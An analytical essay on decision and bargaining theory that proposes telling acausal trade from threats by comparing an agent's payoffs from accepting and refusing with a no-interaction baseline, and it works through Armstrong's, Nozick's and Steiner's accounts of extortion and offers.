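# Surplus creation and value destruction as a test for telling acausal trade from threats

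## Deals between agents that never meet

Acausal trade is a deal between agents that cannot affect each other. Each agent keeps the deal because it predicts how the other decides. The agents may be too far apart for any signal to pass between them, and Armstrong (2019), in *"Fully" acausal trade*, allows that they may not even be sure the other exists. The idea belongs to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, and to bargaining theory, the study of how agents divide what they can gain by agreeing. It grew out of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected.

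An agent open to such deals has to decide which ones to accept. Some requests from a distant agent will be worth granting for what it gives in return, but others will be extortion, in which it demands a concession and threatens damage if refused. One proposed test for telling the two apart takes as its baseline what each party would get if neither took the other into account. A trade leaves both parties better off than this baseline, while extortion works by threatening to leave one of them worse off.

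### How prediction takes the place of contact

The simplest case has two agents who think alike. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) place an agent and her psychological twin in separate rooms, unable to communicate. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000, and if both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. An agent who considers only the effects of her own act will defect, because she can't change what happens in the other room and defecting earns her an extra $1,000 either way. Her twin reasons identically, so both leave with $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that she should instead ask what their shared reasoning ought to conclude. Since it will reach the same conclusion in both rooms, her choice is between $1,000,000 and $1,000, and she cooperates.

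*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) reports that many decision theorists consider it rational to defect in a prisoner's dilemma even against a perfect copy of oneself. An agent that weighs only the causal effects of its acts will turn down any deal with a partner it cannot affect. It will also ignore threats from such a distant agent, because giving in would not cause that agent to do anything differently. Agents that take account of how others predict them are open to both trades and threats from agents they never meet, so they need a way to tell the two apart.

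The two parties need not be twins. In open-source game theory, each player commits to a program that can read the other player's program and choose its action accordingly. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) restates the equilibrium that Tennenholtz introduced for such games in 2004, in which neither player could do better by submitting a different program. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) credits Howard and McAfee with early examples of programs that cooperate when they face themselves and never cooperate when the opponent defects. FairBot, a later program of this kind, cooperates if it can find a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), two FairBots run on separate computers in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment,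 so neither printout has any causal effect on the other. Even so, no opponent can exploit a FairBot by defecting, because FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects. This also addresses the worry that one party might back out at the last minute, since a good enough prediction of that party already includes the backing out.

A trade also requires that the parties want different things. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, imagines an agent who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. She can raise her own utility by 1, or raise the utility of distant agents with other values by 100. Another agent, living elsewhere, values art and interesting things. Her world is already full of them, but it also contains a lot of suffering that she could easily relieve. If the two think in similar ways, each can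 take her own decision to help as evidence that the other will help too, and both gain. This works only if each cares about what happens where the other lives, because an agent who is indifferent to a distant region can't benefit from anything done there.

Oesterheld's agents rely on thinking alike. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, uses "acausal trade" for the more general idea that agents could negotiate and enforce a deal by simulating each other. He sees no principled line between the two, but suspects that humans could at most rely on similar thinking and that mutual simulation is probably feasible only for superhuman AI systems.

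### A deal worth 10 units

An example from Treutlein shows where the gain comes from. Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5, and each cares about what both of them spend. Every unit spent on Alice's goals is worth the same to her, while spending on Bob's goals has diminishing returns, separately for Alice's units and his own. If each spends everything on their own goals, Alice ends with a utility of 10 and Bob with about 3.16. If each instead spends about 1.85 units on Bob's goals and the rest on Alice's, Alice gets about 11.3 and Bob about 3.85. Bob gives up units that added little to his utility and gets a smaller number from Alice that add more.

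In a simplified version, Alice and Bob each get 0 if neither takes the other into account. This is their no-interaction outcome. A deal would create 10 units, which they can divide in any proportion. These 10 units are the surplus, which is the total gain over the no-interaction outcome that a deal makes available to the parties.

To reach the deal without meeting, Alice works out what Bob would do if he predicted that she would carry out her part, and what he would do if he predicted that she would not. If he would carry out his part only in the first case, she secures his help by being an agent who carries out hers. Bob reasons the same way about her. Both must be able to commit, which means fixing a policy in advance and following it even when doing so leaves them worse off. Alice's part uses up resources that, apart from the deal, she would rather keep. If she were the sort of agent who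 kept them, Bob would have predicted it, and there would be no deal.

If bargaining fails, each party gets its disagreement outcome, which Treutlein's formal definition of a bargaining problem requires. In the plain version of the example, Alice and Bob each get 0 if they fail to agree, which is also their no-interaction outcome. But if Alice has committed to doing Bob 5 units of harm should he decline, his disagreement outcome is −5, while his no-interaction outcome is still 0. Treutlein's definition allows the disagreement point to be either what happens when everyone simply pursues their own goals or a "threat point" that the players choose in order to bargain better. He adds that it is unclear what the disagreement point should be when no actual bargaining takes place.

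The common unit is a fairly strong simplifying assumption. Multiplying an agent's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, doesn't change its preferences, so two agents' utilities have no natural shared scale. In Treutlein's case Alice gains about 1.3 and Bob about 0.7, but these figures don't show who gained more. Treutlein argues that an equal split of the gains makes sense only where the parties have a currency that is worth the same to both. The size of the surplus and the evenness of a split depend on the scale chosen for each agent. But the test mainly compares Bob's outcome with his no-interaction outcome, and whether he ends up above or below it doesn't depend on the scale, because stretching or shifting his utilities never changes their order.

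### How the same prediction can carry a threat

Suppose that Alice could also produce, in her own part of the universe, something that Bob hates. She has no use for it, and making it would use up some of her resources, but she adopts a policy of making it unless Bob spends resources on her goals. If Bob can predict Alice well enough to trade with her, he can predict this policy too, without any message passing between them. If Alice predicts that he would give in, the policy brings her his resources and she never has to carry it out. A threat in this sense is a commitment to make the other party worse off than it would be with no interaction if it refuses a demand. Threats work in the same way as the trade, because in both cases Alice makes her actions depend on what she predicts about Bob.

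*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how threats work, gives an example of a threat that, unlike a trade, creates no surplus whether or not the victim pays. Two people own $10,000 each. One of them has a button that would destroy all of the other's money at a cost of $500 to herself, and she demands $1,000 not to press it. If he pays, she has $11,000 and he has $9,000, so the total is still $20,000. If he refuses and she presses the button, she has $9,500 and he has nothing, so the total falls by $10,500.

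Treutlein is unsure whether threats of this kind would arise between agents who never communicate. He says coercion should not matter where cooperation rests on similar thinking, since nobody makes an explicit threat. But he grants that threats might matter for the same reason that bargaining does. An agent that works out its expectations by imagining a negotiation may also imagine threats being made in it.

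### Refusing as a policy

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who holds information that incriminates both herself and her target. She has written a program that will publish it unless the target wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000, and she cannot stop the program once it is running. She does not want to incriminate herself, so she runs it only if she predicts that the target will pay. A target who receives the blackmail letter seems to be choosing between losing $1,000 and losing $1,000,000, so paying looks obvious. But if the blackmailer predicts perfectly, only people who would pay receive the letter, and someone who would refuse loses nothing.

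Soares and Fallenstein describe a similar case with larger amounts. A researcher has a computer virus that, once deployed, will cost both him and a wealthy artificial agent at least $150 million unless the agent sends him $100 million. He deploys it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, refusing costs the agent at least $50 million more than paying. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that an agent should choose a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every observation it might make, and then follow it whatever it observes. A policy of refusing costs the agent nothing here, because the researcher never deploys the virus against an agent that would refuse.

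Real predictors make mistakes, and the case for refusing weakens as they make more. Let *d* be the demand, *h* the harm, and *p* the chance that the threatener goes ahead against an agent that would in fact refuse. If an agent that pays always attracts the threat, it loses *d*, while an agent that refuses loses *p* times *h* on average. Refusing is therefore better as long as *p* is below *d*/*h*, a limit that is lowest when the threatener asks for little and threatens great harm. For the blackmail letter the limit is 1 in 1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares take an error rate of 0.09%, at which refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so their agent refuses. They add that the agent would pay at 0.011%, which looks like a slip for 0.11%. For the virus the limit is two thirds, so refusing is the better policy even against a poor predictor.

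A harder problem is that both stories assume the threatener acts only if it predicts that the target will give in. A threatener who goes ahead regardless will carry out the threat against every agent that refuses, so refusing doesn't protect the target. An agent might want to be this stubborn in the hope that targets will recognize it and give in, but targets also want to be stubborn so that threateners will recognize it and desist. If the agents never exchange a signal, it is not clear what it would mean for one of them to commit first.

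### Why a blanket answer does badly

Refusal still works against any threatener who responds to predictions. If Bob refuses every proposal, he is a poor target for threats, but he gets 0 from Alice instead of a share of 10 units, and he loses as much again with every other potential partner. If he accepts every proposal, he gets his share from Alice but becomes worth threatening, and any agent able to harm him can extract up to the value of the harm. He needs a policy of accepting trades and refusing threats, so he has to be able to distinguish them.

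Telling acausal trade from threats is harder than it sounds. The post *extortion and trade negotiations* already called the difficulty "an old point".

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) illustrates why blackmail is hard to distinguish from ordinary trade. Blackmailers would probably leave an agent alone if they believed it would never pay, but the agent first has to know which demands count as blackmail. A negotiator who will not settle for less than $80 seems close to a blackmailer, while one who asks for $50 seems reasonable, and nobody objects to a barista who withholds a latte until the customer pays $3.95. All three refuse to deliver unless they get their price, so an agent that rejected every conditional demand would also be unable to buy coffee.

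Bob has less to go on than the customer. He cannot consult a contract or Alice's reputation, and he will never hear how she phrases the proposal. He has only his predictions of what she would do if he agreed or declined, and perhaps some idea of what she would have done had she never taken him into account.

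## The test: comparing both answers with no interaction

Bob can check whether accepting Alice's proposal would leave him better or worse off than having no interaction with her, and he can do the same for refusing. In the simplified example, both agents get 0 without interaction, so a positive number is a gain and a negative number is a loss.

These comparisons sort Alice's possible proposals into four kinds. In a trade, she and Bob split the 10 units of surplus equally, and both stay at 0 if he declines. In extortion, she demands a concession that would lose him 3 units and gain her 8. If he refuses, she produces the thing he hates, and he loses 6 units while she loses 1. A bad offer is the same demand without the threat. In a mixed offer, Alice proposes a deal that gives Bob 2.5 of the 10 units of surplus, but she will produce the thing he hates if he declines.

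| Proposal | Bob if he accepts | Bob if he refuses | Alice if he accepts | Alice if he refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | +5 | 0 | +5 | 0 |
| Extortion | −3 | −6 | +8 | −1 |
| Bad offer | −3 | 0 | +8 | 0 |
| Mixed offer | +2.5 | −6 | +7.5 | −1 |

Trades, extortion and bad offers are easy to tell apart by comparing the result of each answer Bob could give with no interaction. A trade makes Bob better off if he accepts and no worse off if he refuses. Extortion leaves him worse off whether he accepts or refuses. A bad offer leaves him worse off only if he accepts, so he refuses.

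Armstrong (2013), in *Duller blackmail definitions*, asked what meaningfully distinguishes a baron who threatens to publish his correspondence with a countess from an owner who offers a collector an object at a fixed price. Richard Kennaway replied in a comment that the threat leaves the countess worse off than if the baron had never made it, whether she yields or refuses, while a collector who rejects the offer is exactly where he was before. Armstrong objected that an owner who commits to rejecting lower bids also makes the collector worse off than he would be without the commitment. Kennaway answered that the collector is still no worse off than if the negotiation had never opened. The baseline for both comparisons is therefore no interaction. If Alice insists on terms that give Bob 2 units, he does worse than he would with a more generous partner, but better than he would with no partner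 at all.

The size of the demand doesn't matter either. Armstrong suggested a gentler baron, who will return the letters if the countess spends an evening talking things over with him. If she would rather not, accepting and refusing both leave her worse off than if he had never approached her, so this is still extortion.

### The mixed offer

The two comparisons give different results for the mixed offer. Bob ends up at 2.5 if he accepts, as he might in a trade, and at −6 if he refuses, as he would under extortion. The proposed test describes trade by what happens if Bob accepts and extortion by what happens if he refuses. The mixed offer fits both descriptions, because Alice and Bob would each gain from the deal and Bob would lose by refusing, while the bad offer fits neither.

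The definitions in *Factors of extortion scenarios* also overlap for Alice's mixed offer, which counts as both positive-sum trade and extortion. The paper defines positive-sum trade as agents changing their actions so that both are better off than the default, and extortion as one agent threatening to make the other worse off than the default unless it gets resources.

Hillel Steiner, in an article of 1974–75, called proposals of this kind "throffers", from "threat" and "offer". One example is a proposal to pay the recipient £100 for killing a man and to kill the recipient if he refuses. Steiner compared both compliance and noncompliance with what would normally have happened had nobody intervened. An offer makes compliance better than this norm and leaves noncompliance equal to it. A threat makes both worse, and a throffer makes compliance better and noncompliance worse.

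Steiner also pointed out that the force of a proposal depends only on the gap between the two answers. For Bob the gap is 5 units in the trade, 3 under extortion and 8.5 in the mixed offer, so the mixed offer gives him the strongest reason to agree and extortion the weakest. If Bob looked only at this gap, he would accept all three, and Alice, who can predict him, would know that threats work on him. Comparing both answers with no interaction also shows him whether he gains or loses by being an agent to whom Alice makes such proposals.

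Robert Stevens disputed Steiner's classification with the example of someone who offers a handful of beans for a cow and will kill the owner if he refuses. The owner would rather keep his cow and hear no proposal than face either outcome, so on Steiner's account this is a threat. Stevens counted it as a throffer because he compared each action with the same action had nobody made the proposal, and the beans make giving up the cow more attractive than giving it up for nothing. Steiner's comparison is more useful for Bob's purposes. If Alice demands a concession that sets Bob back 4 units and gives him something worth 1 in return, he is still 3 units worse off and has no reason to welcome the proposal.

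The mixed offer is hard for Bob to respond to as well as to classify. If he uses only the accept comparison, he takes the deal, and Alice can shift the terms of her deals in her favor by attaching threats. If he uses only the refuse comparison, he turns the deal down, which means giving up 2.5 units and losing 6 more if she carries out the threat.

### Armstrong's decision tree

Armstrong gives a stricter definition of extortion, using a decision tree with two players, an extorter and a victim. The extorter moves first and can either do nothing, which leads to the default, or make a threat. If she threatens him, the victim surrenders or resists. Surrender ends the game, but if he resists, the extorter either carries out the threat or drops it.

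With Alice as the extorter, the default is 0 for both. If Bob surrenders, she gets 8 and he gets −3. If he resists and she carries out the threat, she gets −1 and he gets −6. Suppose that making a threat and then dropping it costs nothing, so that this branch also ends with 0 for both. Armstrong's conditions then come to four requirements:

- Surrender is Alice's best outcome. Here she gets 8, against 0 or −1 elsewhere. Without this she would have no reason to threaten.
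- Surrender is worse for Bob than the default (−3 against 0).
- Carrying out the threat is worse for Alice than dropping it, and worse than the default (−1 against 0 in both cases).
- The carried-out threat is worse for Bob than the default (−6 against 0).

Armstrong uses "threat" more broadly than this report does, and he says that a threat alone is not extortion. In a trade negotiation, both sides keep making offers with the implicit threat of walking away. If Alice walked away from an equal split, she would lose her own 5 units, so walking away resembles a threat in that it would hurt her. But Bob would end up at 0, which is not below the default, and extortion requires that a victim who resists end up below it. Armstrong adds that a victim of extortion would much prefer that the extorter be unable to make credible threats at all.

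Bob's two inequalities compare his payoffs from accepting and from refusing with the default of no interaction, and extortion must leave him worse off in both cases. A bad offer is not extortion because refusing it leaves Bob at 0. The mixed offer is not extortion either, because accepting it leaves him at 2.5 and Armstrong requires surrender to be worse than the default. However, Bob loses exactly as much by refusing the mixed offer as by refusing the extortionate demand.

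Carrying out the threat must leave Alice worse off, which rules out people who would do the harm anyway. If she enjoyed making the thing Bob hates, she would make it whether or not he could give her something to stop. The default would then already include it, and he would gain by giving her a little to hold back. *Factors of extortion scenarios* is slightly looser, since it allows for threats that leave the threatener no worse off for carrying them out.

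Armstrong's list doesn't require the victim to lose more by resisting than by surrendering, though the threat needs this in order to work. If the thing Alice threatens to make would lose Bob only 2 units, every condition on the list would still hold, but Bob would do better to resist and lose 2 than to surrender and lose 3. Alejandro, another commenter on Armstrong's 2013 post, included the missing condition in his own definition. His blackmailer announces that the status quo is no longer available. The victim loses *x* by complying and a larger amount *z* by refusing, while the blackmailer gains if the victim complies. For Bob, *x* is 3 and *z* is 6. Alejandro put no condition on how the blackmailer fares after a refusal, so his definition also covers a robber who will hurt the victim and take the money anyway. When a reader pointed this out, Alejandro said he was happy to call robbery extortion.

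The last branch of the tree shows why extortion depends on commitment. Once Bob has resisted, Alice does better by dropping the threat than by carrying it out. If he expects her to decide at that point, he will resist, and the threat will gain her nothing. To make the threat work, she has to rule out dropping it. If she and Bob never meet, she does this by fixing her policy in advance. If Bob predicts that policy correctly, he must choose between −3 and −6.

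If he predicts that she would drop the threat after a refusal, refusing leaves him at 0, and her demand is only a bad offer. The comparison between refusing and no interaction therefore has to use what Alice would actually do, whatever she claims or intends. A blackmailer may sincerely mean to tell the victim's friends a secret but have no way to reach them. If the victim can predict this, he can refuse without losing anything.

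### Regret and productive exchange

One reply to Armstrong's tree distinguishes trade from extortion by whether someone has reason to regret meeting the other party. An extortionist's victim does, since he would have been better off if she had never been there, but a customer who buys something he badly needs does not. The reply contrasts an insurer, who may describe the danger of fire vividly but doesn't create it, with a protection racket, which has to burn some people's property or at least be able to.

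Regret covers the whole interaction, while the gap between the two answers covers only the moment of choice. If Bob must choose between −3 and −6, he may be glad that he can take the −3 and still wish that Alice had never noticed him. But regret doesn't settle whether the mixed offer is a trade or a threat, because it depends on how Bob answers. He is glad that he met Alice if he accepts and ends up at 2.5, but wishes he hadn't if he refuses and she carries out the threat.

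The word "blackmail" once covered both trades and threats. Hardin, in *Blackmailing for Mutual Good*, traces it to the tribute that English people living along the Scottish border paid to Scottish chieftains for immunity from raids. If the chieftains were protecting them from other raiders, Hardin considers this an ordinary exchange of services. Paying the chieftains to hold off their own raids was not such an exchange.

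The philosopher Robert Nozick drew a similar distinction in 1974 between protective services and a protection racket. Roughly, he called an activity productive if it makes the buyer better off than if the seller had nothing to do with him. Wysocki (2024), in *Blackmail, Unproductive Exchanges, Fraud, and the Libertarian Theory of Voluntariness*, restates Nozick's account as two conditions that an unproductive exchange must meet. The "drop-dead condition", a name taken from the economist Murray Rothbard, is that the buyer would be no worse off if the seller dropped dead or had nothing to do with him. The "delegalization condition" is that the buyer would be no worse off if nobody could make such exchanges.

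Nozick's example of a neighbor shows why he needs both conditions. Suppose Bob's neighbor plans to put up an ugly structure that would leave Bob 6 units worse off than an empty lot would, and asks Bob for 3 units to give up the plan. If the neighbor wants the structure for himself, Bob would be better off had the neighbor never existed, so the drop-dead condition holds. But a ban on such payments would leave Bob with the structure, at −6 instead of −3, so the exchange is productive. Now suppose the neighbor has no interest in the structure and planned it only to get Bob to pay him. Under a ban he would have no reason to build, and Bob would be at 0 instead of −3, so the exchange is unproductive.

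In both versions Bob chooses between −3 and −6, but the outcome without interaction is −6 if the neighbor wants the structure and 0 if he doesn't. Paying a neighbor who wants it is a trade that gains Bob 3 units, while paying one who doesn't is giving in to extortion. The example also exposes a weakness in the regret version, because Bob may well wish that a neighbor who wants the structure had never moved in, even though paying him is a good deal. "Never having met" someone therefore has to mean that the other party exists and pursues his own plans without regard to Bob, and people often disagree about what those plans would have been.

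Nozick applied the same reasoning to blackmail. Victims value a blackmailer's silence and pay for it, but they would have been as well off if he had never existed, and no worse off if he had been unable to sell it. Nozick did let a seller of silence charge for what he gives up. An author who finds an embarrassing fact that would help sell his book may ask the person it concerns for the royalties he would lose by leaving it out. If those royalties are $2,000, he may ask for that much, even if the person would pay $50,000 to keep the fact secret. The two comparisons set no such limit on the price. Without any interaction the author would have printed the fact, so the person gains by paying anything less than secrecy is worth to him.

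Nozick noticed that if this blackmailer had not existed, someone else might have discovered the secret and demanded more, in which case the victim is better off with the blackmailer he has. Nozick thought a more exact statement wasn't worth the effort. Wysocki removes the problem by imagining that the blackmailer is gone, nobody takes his place and everything else stays the same.

The main criticism of Nozick's account concerns a blackmailer who would carry out his threat. Wysocki considers a demand for $10,000 to keep an embarrassing secret from the victim's friends. If the blackmailer is bluffing, a ban on the deal doesn't hurt the victim, because the secret is safe either way. If he intends to reveal it, a ban takes away the victim's chance to buy his silence, and the secret may come out. Wysocki concludes that only the sincere blackmailer is productive. This would group real threats with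 ordinary trade, which is the opposite of what Bob needs.

The argument assumes that the blackmailer would still want to reveal the secret if nobody could pay him to keep it. This is doubtful when he formed the intention only to get paid, and Wysocki reports that a referee worried about this assumption. Nozick's wording concerns a danger that would not exist without the possibility of payment. Alice fits that description, because the thing Bob hates is of no use to her and making it leaves her 1 unit worse off. If Bob had no way of paying her, she would have no reason to adopt the policy. The criticism holds for a blackmailer who would reveal the secret anyway, out of spite. But then the victim's no-interaction outcome already includes the exposure, so paying for silence also counts as a trade under the accept and refuse comparisons.

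Wysocki also argues that a libertarian such as Nozick should not ban unproductive exchanges that involve no fraud. This is an objection to using productivity as a legal standard, but Bob only has to decide which proposals to accept, so he can use the comparison regardless of what the law should permit.

### Both parties have to gain

The test associates trade with creating a surplus, but if a higher total were enough, some extortion would pass. When Bob gives in to the extortionate demand, Alice gains 8 units and he loses 3, so together they are 5 units better off than with no interaction. Because Alice gains more from the concession than Bob loses, she could have bought it instead of using a threat to get it without paying. If she had paid him 4 units in a currency they value equally, she would have come out 4 ahead and he would have come out 1 ahead.

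A trade must therefore leave each party better off than it would be with no interaction. A gain in the total is not enough, and the total is also unreliable because the two agents' utilities have no shared scale. If Alice's utilities are divided by 4, her gain from the extortion falls from 8 to 2, and the extortion then appears to lower the total by 1.

The other way to find a surplus in extortion is to compare against the wrong outcome. Compared with Alice carrying out her threat, Bob's surrender leaves her 9 units better off and him 3 units better off, which looks like a trade. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that extortion generally has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade, because payment leaves both parties better off than the worst case.

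In a comment on Armstrong's 2013 post, Oscar Cunningham compared blackmail with an ordinary sale. If an owner values an object at £9 and a buyer values it at £1,000, a sale creates £991 for them to divide. Suppose instead that one person holds letters that incriminate them both, and that publication would cost the holder *M* and the other person *N*. Destroying the letters instead of publishing them creates *M* + *N* to divide. Cunningham suggested that the letters seem more like blackmail because there is a natural way to divide this amount, in which the holder gets *M* and the other person gets *N*, as if the holder had destroyed the letters without asking for anything. But that natural split is the no-interaction outcome, since it leaves both people where they would have been if nobody had made a demand.

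### Where the destruction happens

The other half of the test associates threats with destroying value, but Alice's threat destroys value only if she carries it out. That would leave her at −1 and Bob at −6, a combined loss of 7 units. If he gives in, or if she predicts a refusal and leaves him alone, nothing is destroyed. The loss occurs only when she predicts him wrongly or goes ahead despite expecting a refusal. Extortion could therefore be common among agents who predict each other well, yet destroy almost no value.

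A threat can waste resources even when it succeeds. A protection racket has to maintain its ability to burn down shops, and if Alice had to use half a unit of resources preparing to make the thing Bob hates, that half unit would be lost even if he gave in. But an agent that already has the means to do harm can make a threat without using any more.

The mixed offer leaves even less evidence of a threat. If Bob accepts, Alice gets 7.5 units and he gets 2.5, which uses up the whole surplus of 10. The outcome would be the same if she had refused to settle for less than 7.5 and had planned nothing worse than walking away. Armstrong's later post, *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, notes how similar such demands can sound. In its simplified versions, an extorter threatens to hurt someone unless she gets what she wants, and a brinksman threatens to ruin a deal and hurt the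 other party unless he gets a better offer. According to the post, the key difference is the default point.

For Bob, Alice's threat differs from plain insistence on 7.5 units in what happens if he refuses. He would get −6 under the threat and 0 under plain insistence. If he accepts, neither happens, so he has to judge her by what she would have done if he had refused.

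## What counts as no interaction

Both of Bob's comparisons depend on his no-interaction outcome, which has been 0 so far only because the example made it 0. A different figure can turn extortion into a trade even if Alice does exactly the same things. There are at least four ways of deciding what the figure should be:

- Nonexistence: the other party isn't there at all.
- Own plans: the other party exists but never considers a deal, and simply pursues its own goals.
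- Status quo: things continue as they are.
- Entitlements: each party respects whatever the other is entitled to.

Suppose Bob's neighbor plays loud music, which is as bad for Bob as losing 20, and asks for 10 to keep quiet. Compared with a silent house, Bob ends up at −10 if he pays and −20 if he refuses. These figures are the same whether the neighbor loves loud music or plays it only to get money out of Bob. The table gives Bob's gain or loss on each baseline, first if he pays and then if he refuses.

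| Baseline | Neighbor plays for pleasure | Neighbor plays to get money |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistence | −10, −20 | −10, −20 |
| Own plans | +10, 0 | −10, −20 |
| Status quo (music already on) | +10, 0 | +10, 0 |
| Entitlements, if Bob has a right to quiet | −10, −20 | −10, −20 |
| Entitlements, if the neighbor has a right to play | +10, 0 | +10, 0 |

A deal fits the pattern of a trade if the payer gains by paying and loses nothing by refusing, and the pattern of extortion if the payer loses either way. Only the own-plans baseline distinguishes the two neighbors, as it did the two versions of Nozick's neighbor with the ugly structure. The music lover would have played anyway, but the other neighbor would not have. If the music is worth 6 to the music lover, being paid 10 not to play leaves him 4 ahead, and the deal creates a surplus of 14. Paying the other neighbor only transfers 10 units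 to him.

Motives can also be mixed. Suppose the neighbor likes his music at a volume that costs Bob 12, but turns it up until it costs 20 before asking Bob for the 10. Bob's outcome on the own-plans baseline is −12, so the offer is mixed because he gains 2 by paying and loses 8 by refusing.

### What Bob would have to know

To use the nonexistence baseline, Bob has to subtract everything the other party does and work out what would have happened instead. This baseline gets the music lover case wrong, and it errs in the other direction when the other party's existence is good for Bob. Suppose Alice makes art for her own enjoyment, and the art is worth 4 to Bob. She demands a concession worth 3 to him and will stop making art if he refuses, though stopping would leave her worse off. This is extortion, because Bob would have had 4 if Alice had followed her own plans, so he is 3 worse off if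 he agrees and 4 worse off if he refuses. The nonexistence baseline makes it look like a trade, because Bob would have had 0 without Alice, so he seems to gain 1 by agreeing and lose nothing by refusing.

The philosopher Michael Gorr accepted a conclusion close to the nonexistence verdict on the music lover. Anderson (2023) reports in *Notes to Coercion*, part of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that Gorr would call it coercive if Smith offered to change his television habits for a fee because Jones disapproved of them. If Bob followed this rule, he would refuse to pay anyone to stop a nuisance, however low the price.

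Applying the own-plans baseline requires knowing the other party's goals and what it would have done if it had not thought of payment. The baseline gives an uncomfortable answer when a passer-by demands $1,000 to pull a child out of a pond. His demand is extortion if he would have saved the child for nothing had he not thought of the money, but a trade if he would have walked past, so the kinder man gets the worse label. Most people would condemn both demands, and probably the callous man's more. Still, the baseline tracks what a refusal would achieve. The kinder man has no reason to demand money if he expects a refusal, whereas the child drowns if the callous man is refused.

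A status quo is much easier to establish, because Bob only needs a record of the recent past. But anyone who does the harm first can then sell relief from it. A neighbor who turned on the music last week in order to sell silence this week counts as a trader. *Coercive Wage Offers* (Zimmerman, 1981) discusses a dictator who takes away his subjects' civil liberties and then returns them gradually in exchange for disagreeable tasks. Each exchange leaves the subjects better off than they were the day before. The status quo can also make an innocent proposal look like a threat. A seller who raises a price makes the buyer worse off than before, but as Zimmerman points out, a buyer who can get a better price elsewhere has only received an unattractive offer.

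The entitlement baseline needs a list of rights that both parties accept, and even a careful list leaves some cases unsettled. Anderson asks whether refusing an easy rescue at sea violates the drowning person's rights, as throwing her overboard would. If it doesn't, a rescuer can demand an exorbitant price without threatening her. The baseline can also fail where everyone agrees about the duties. Stevens's *Coercive Offers* (1988) compares a blackmailer who threatens to tell the press about an affair with one who threatens to tell the police about an attempt to pervert the course of justice. An honest citizen ought to report the crime, so if everyone did their duty the police would already know. Compared with that outcome, the criminal gains by paying for silence. But Stevens observes that people judge both proposals to be threats, and the own-plans baseline also classifies them as threats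 if neither blackmailer would have said anything without the prospect of money.

### Armstrong's disputed defaults

Armstrong's decision tree takes the default as given, but he thinks disagreement about the default is a main reason extortion is hard to identify in practice. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans thought the default was obviously no nuclear missiles in Cuba, while the Soviets thought it equally obvious that countries could station missiles on their allies' territory, as the Americans were doing in Turkey. Each side had its own entitlement baseline, and there was no common authority to choose between the two baselines. The default also depends on when it is set. Once the blockade was in place and Soviet ships were approaching, the default seemed to be nuclear war. Complying with almost any demand leaves a country better off than nuclear war, so if Bob sets the baseline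 late enough in a crisis, practically nothing counts as extortion.

In Armstrong's example of a pay dispute, management wants to cut wages. The union says the company has a long-standing policy of decent pay. Management answers that the default is a profitable company, which in a declining industry means declining pay. Both appeal to the status quo, but the union wants to preserve wages and management wants to preserve profits. After some bargaining they reach a rough understanding, and Armstrong asks whether this becomes the default for the rest of the talks. If it does, each concession lowers the baseline for judging the next demand, and one party could push the other far below its original position through a series of losses that each look minor.

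Armstrong's two traders need each other's food and water, and both will die if they don't exchange. If death is the default, both gain from any terms that keep them alive, so the accept comparison rules out almost nothing. Armstrong wonders whether an outcome that neither wants, and that won't realistically happen, can be a default. The alternative default is that they trade at least enough for both to survive. But that default already includes a deal, so a trader who walked away from a bad bargain would count as harming the other, though he had only declined to trade. Death is the better default for the test, even though it makes the test useless for judging how they divide the gain.

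In the last case, a photographer takes pictures of an adulterous couple and sells them back for a lot of money. Armstrong calls this the purest example of blackmail, then changes the details. In one version, the couple happened to be in the background of another picture, and the photographer is charging for the loss of a shot he wanted. In another, he spends his time where couples meet in secret because the extra money is good. An entitlement baseline doesn't help the couple much if he is free to publish his own pictures. *Coercion, Fraud, and What Is Wrong with Blackmail* (2017) notes that some writers distinguish blackmail from extortion on the ground that the blackmailer threatens to do something he was already permitted to do.

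In Armstrong's final variation, no photographer goes looking for couples, but those who work elsewhere can't make a living and change jobs. The ones who remain may have innocent plans, but they are still there because couples pay. Bob could set the baseline by removing one photographer's thoughts of payment, which changes little, or by removing all such payments, in which case these photographers would have left the business too. Motive alone doesn't settle the own-plans baseline when selection has the same effect as a motive.

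Armstrong concludes that norms often shape defaults, and that extortion is clearest when it also breaks a norm or betrays trust. He thinks having some default matters more than having exactly the right one, since people can adjust once they know the default.

### What would happen or what ought to happen

Philosophers have argued about the same choice of baseline since Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". A threat proposes to make someone worse off and an offer proposes to make them better off, so Nozick needed a baseline for comparison. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Coercion*, Kiener calls Nozick's two candidates the statistical baseline (the normally expected course of events) and the moral baseline (the morally required one).

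The normal and moral baselines give different results in Nozick's example of a slave owner who beats his slave every morning, regardless of what the slave does. One day the owner says he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave performs a certain task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, because the owner shouldn't beat him at all. Nozick also described a drug supplier who usually charges an addict $20 and now refuses to supply him unless he beats someone up. This proposal is a threat on the normal baseline, but an offer on the moral one, where the addict would get no drugs anyway. Nozick let the recipient's preference decide between the baselines. The slave prefers the morally required course and the addict prefers the normal one, so both proposals are threats.

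This rule always selects the higher of the two baselines, which makes any proposal look as bad as possible. If Bob used it, he would refuse some deals that would leave him better off than he would otherwise be. Kiener reports that Daniel Lyons also criticized Nozick for giving the recipient's preference this role.

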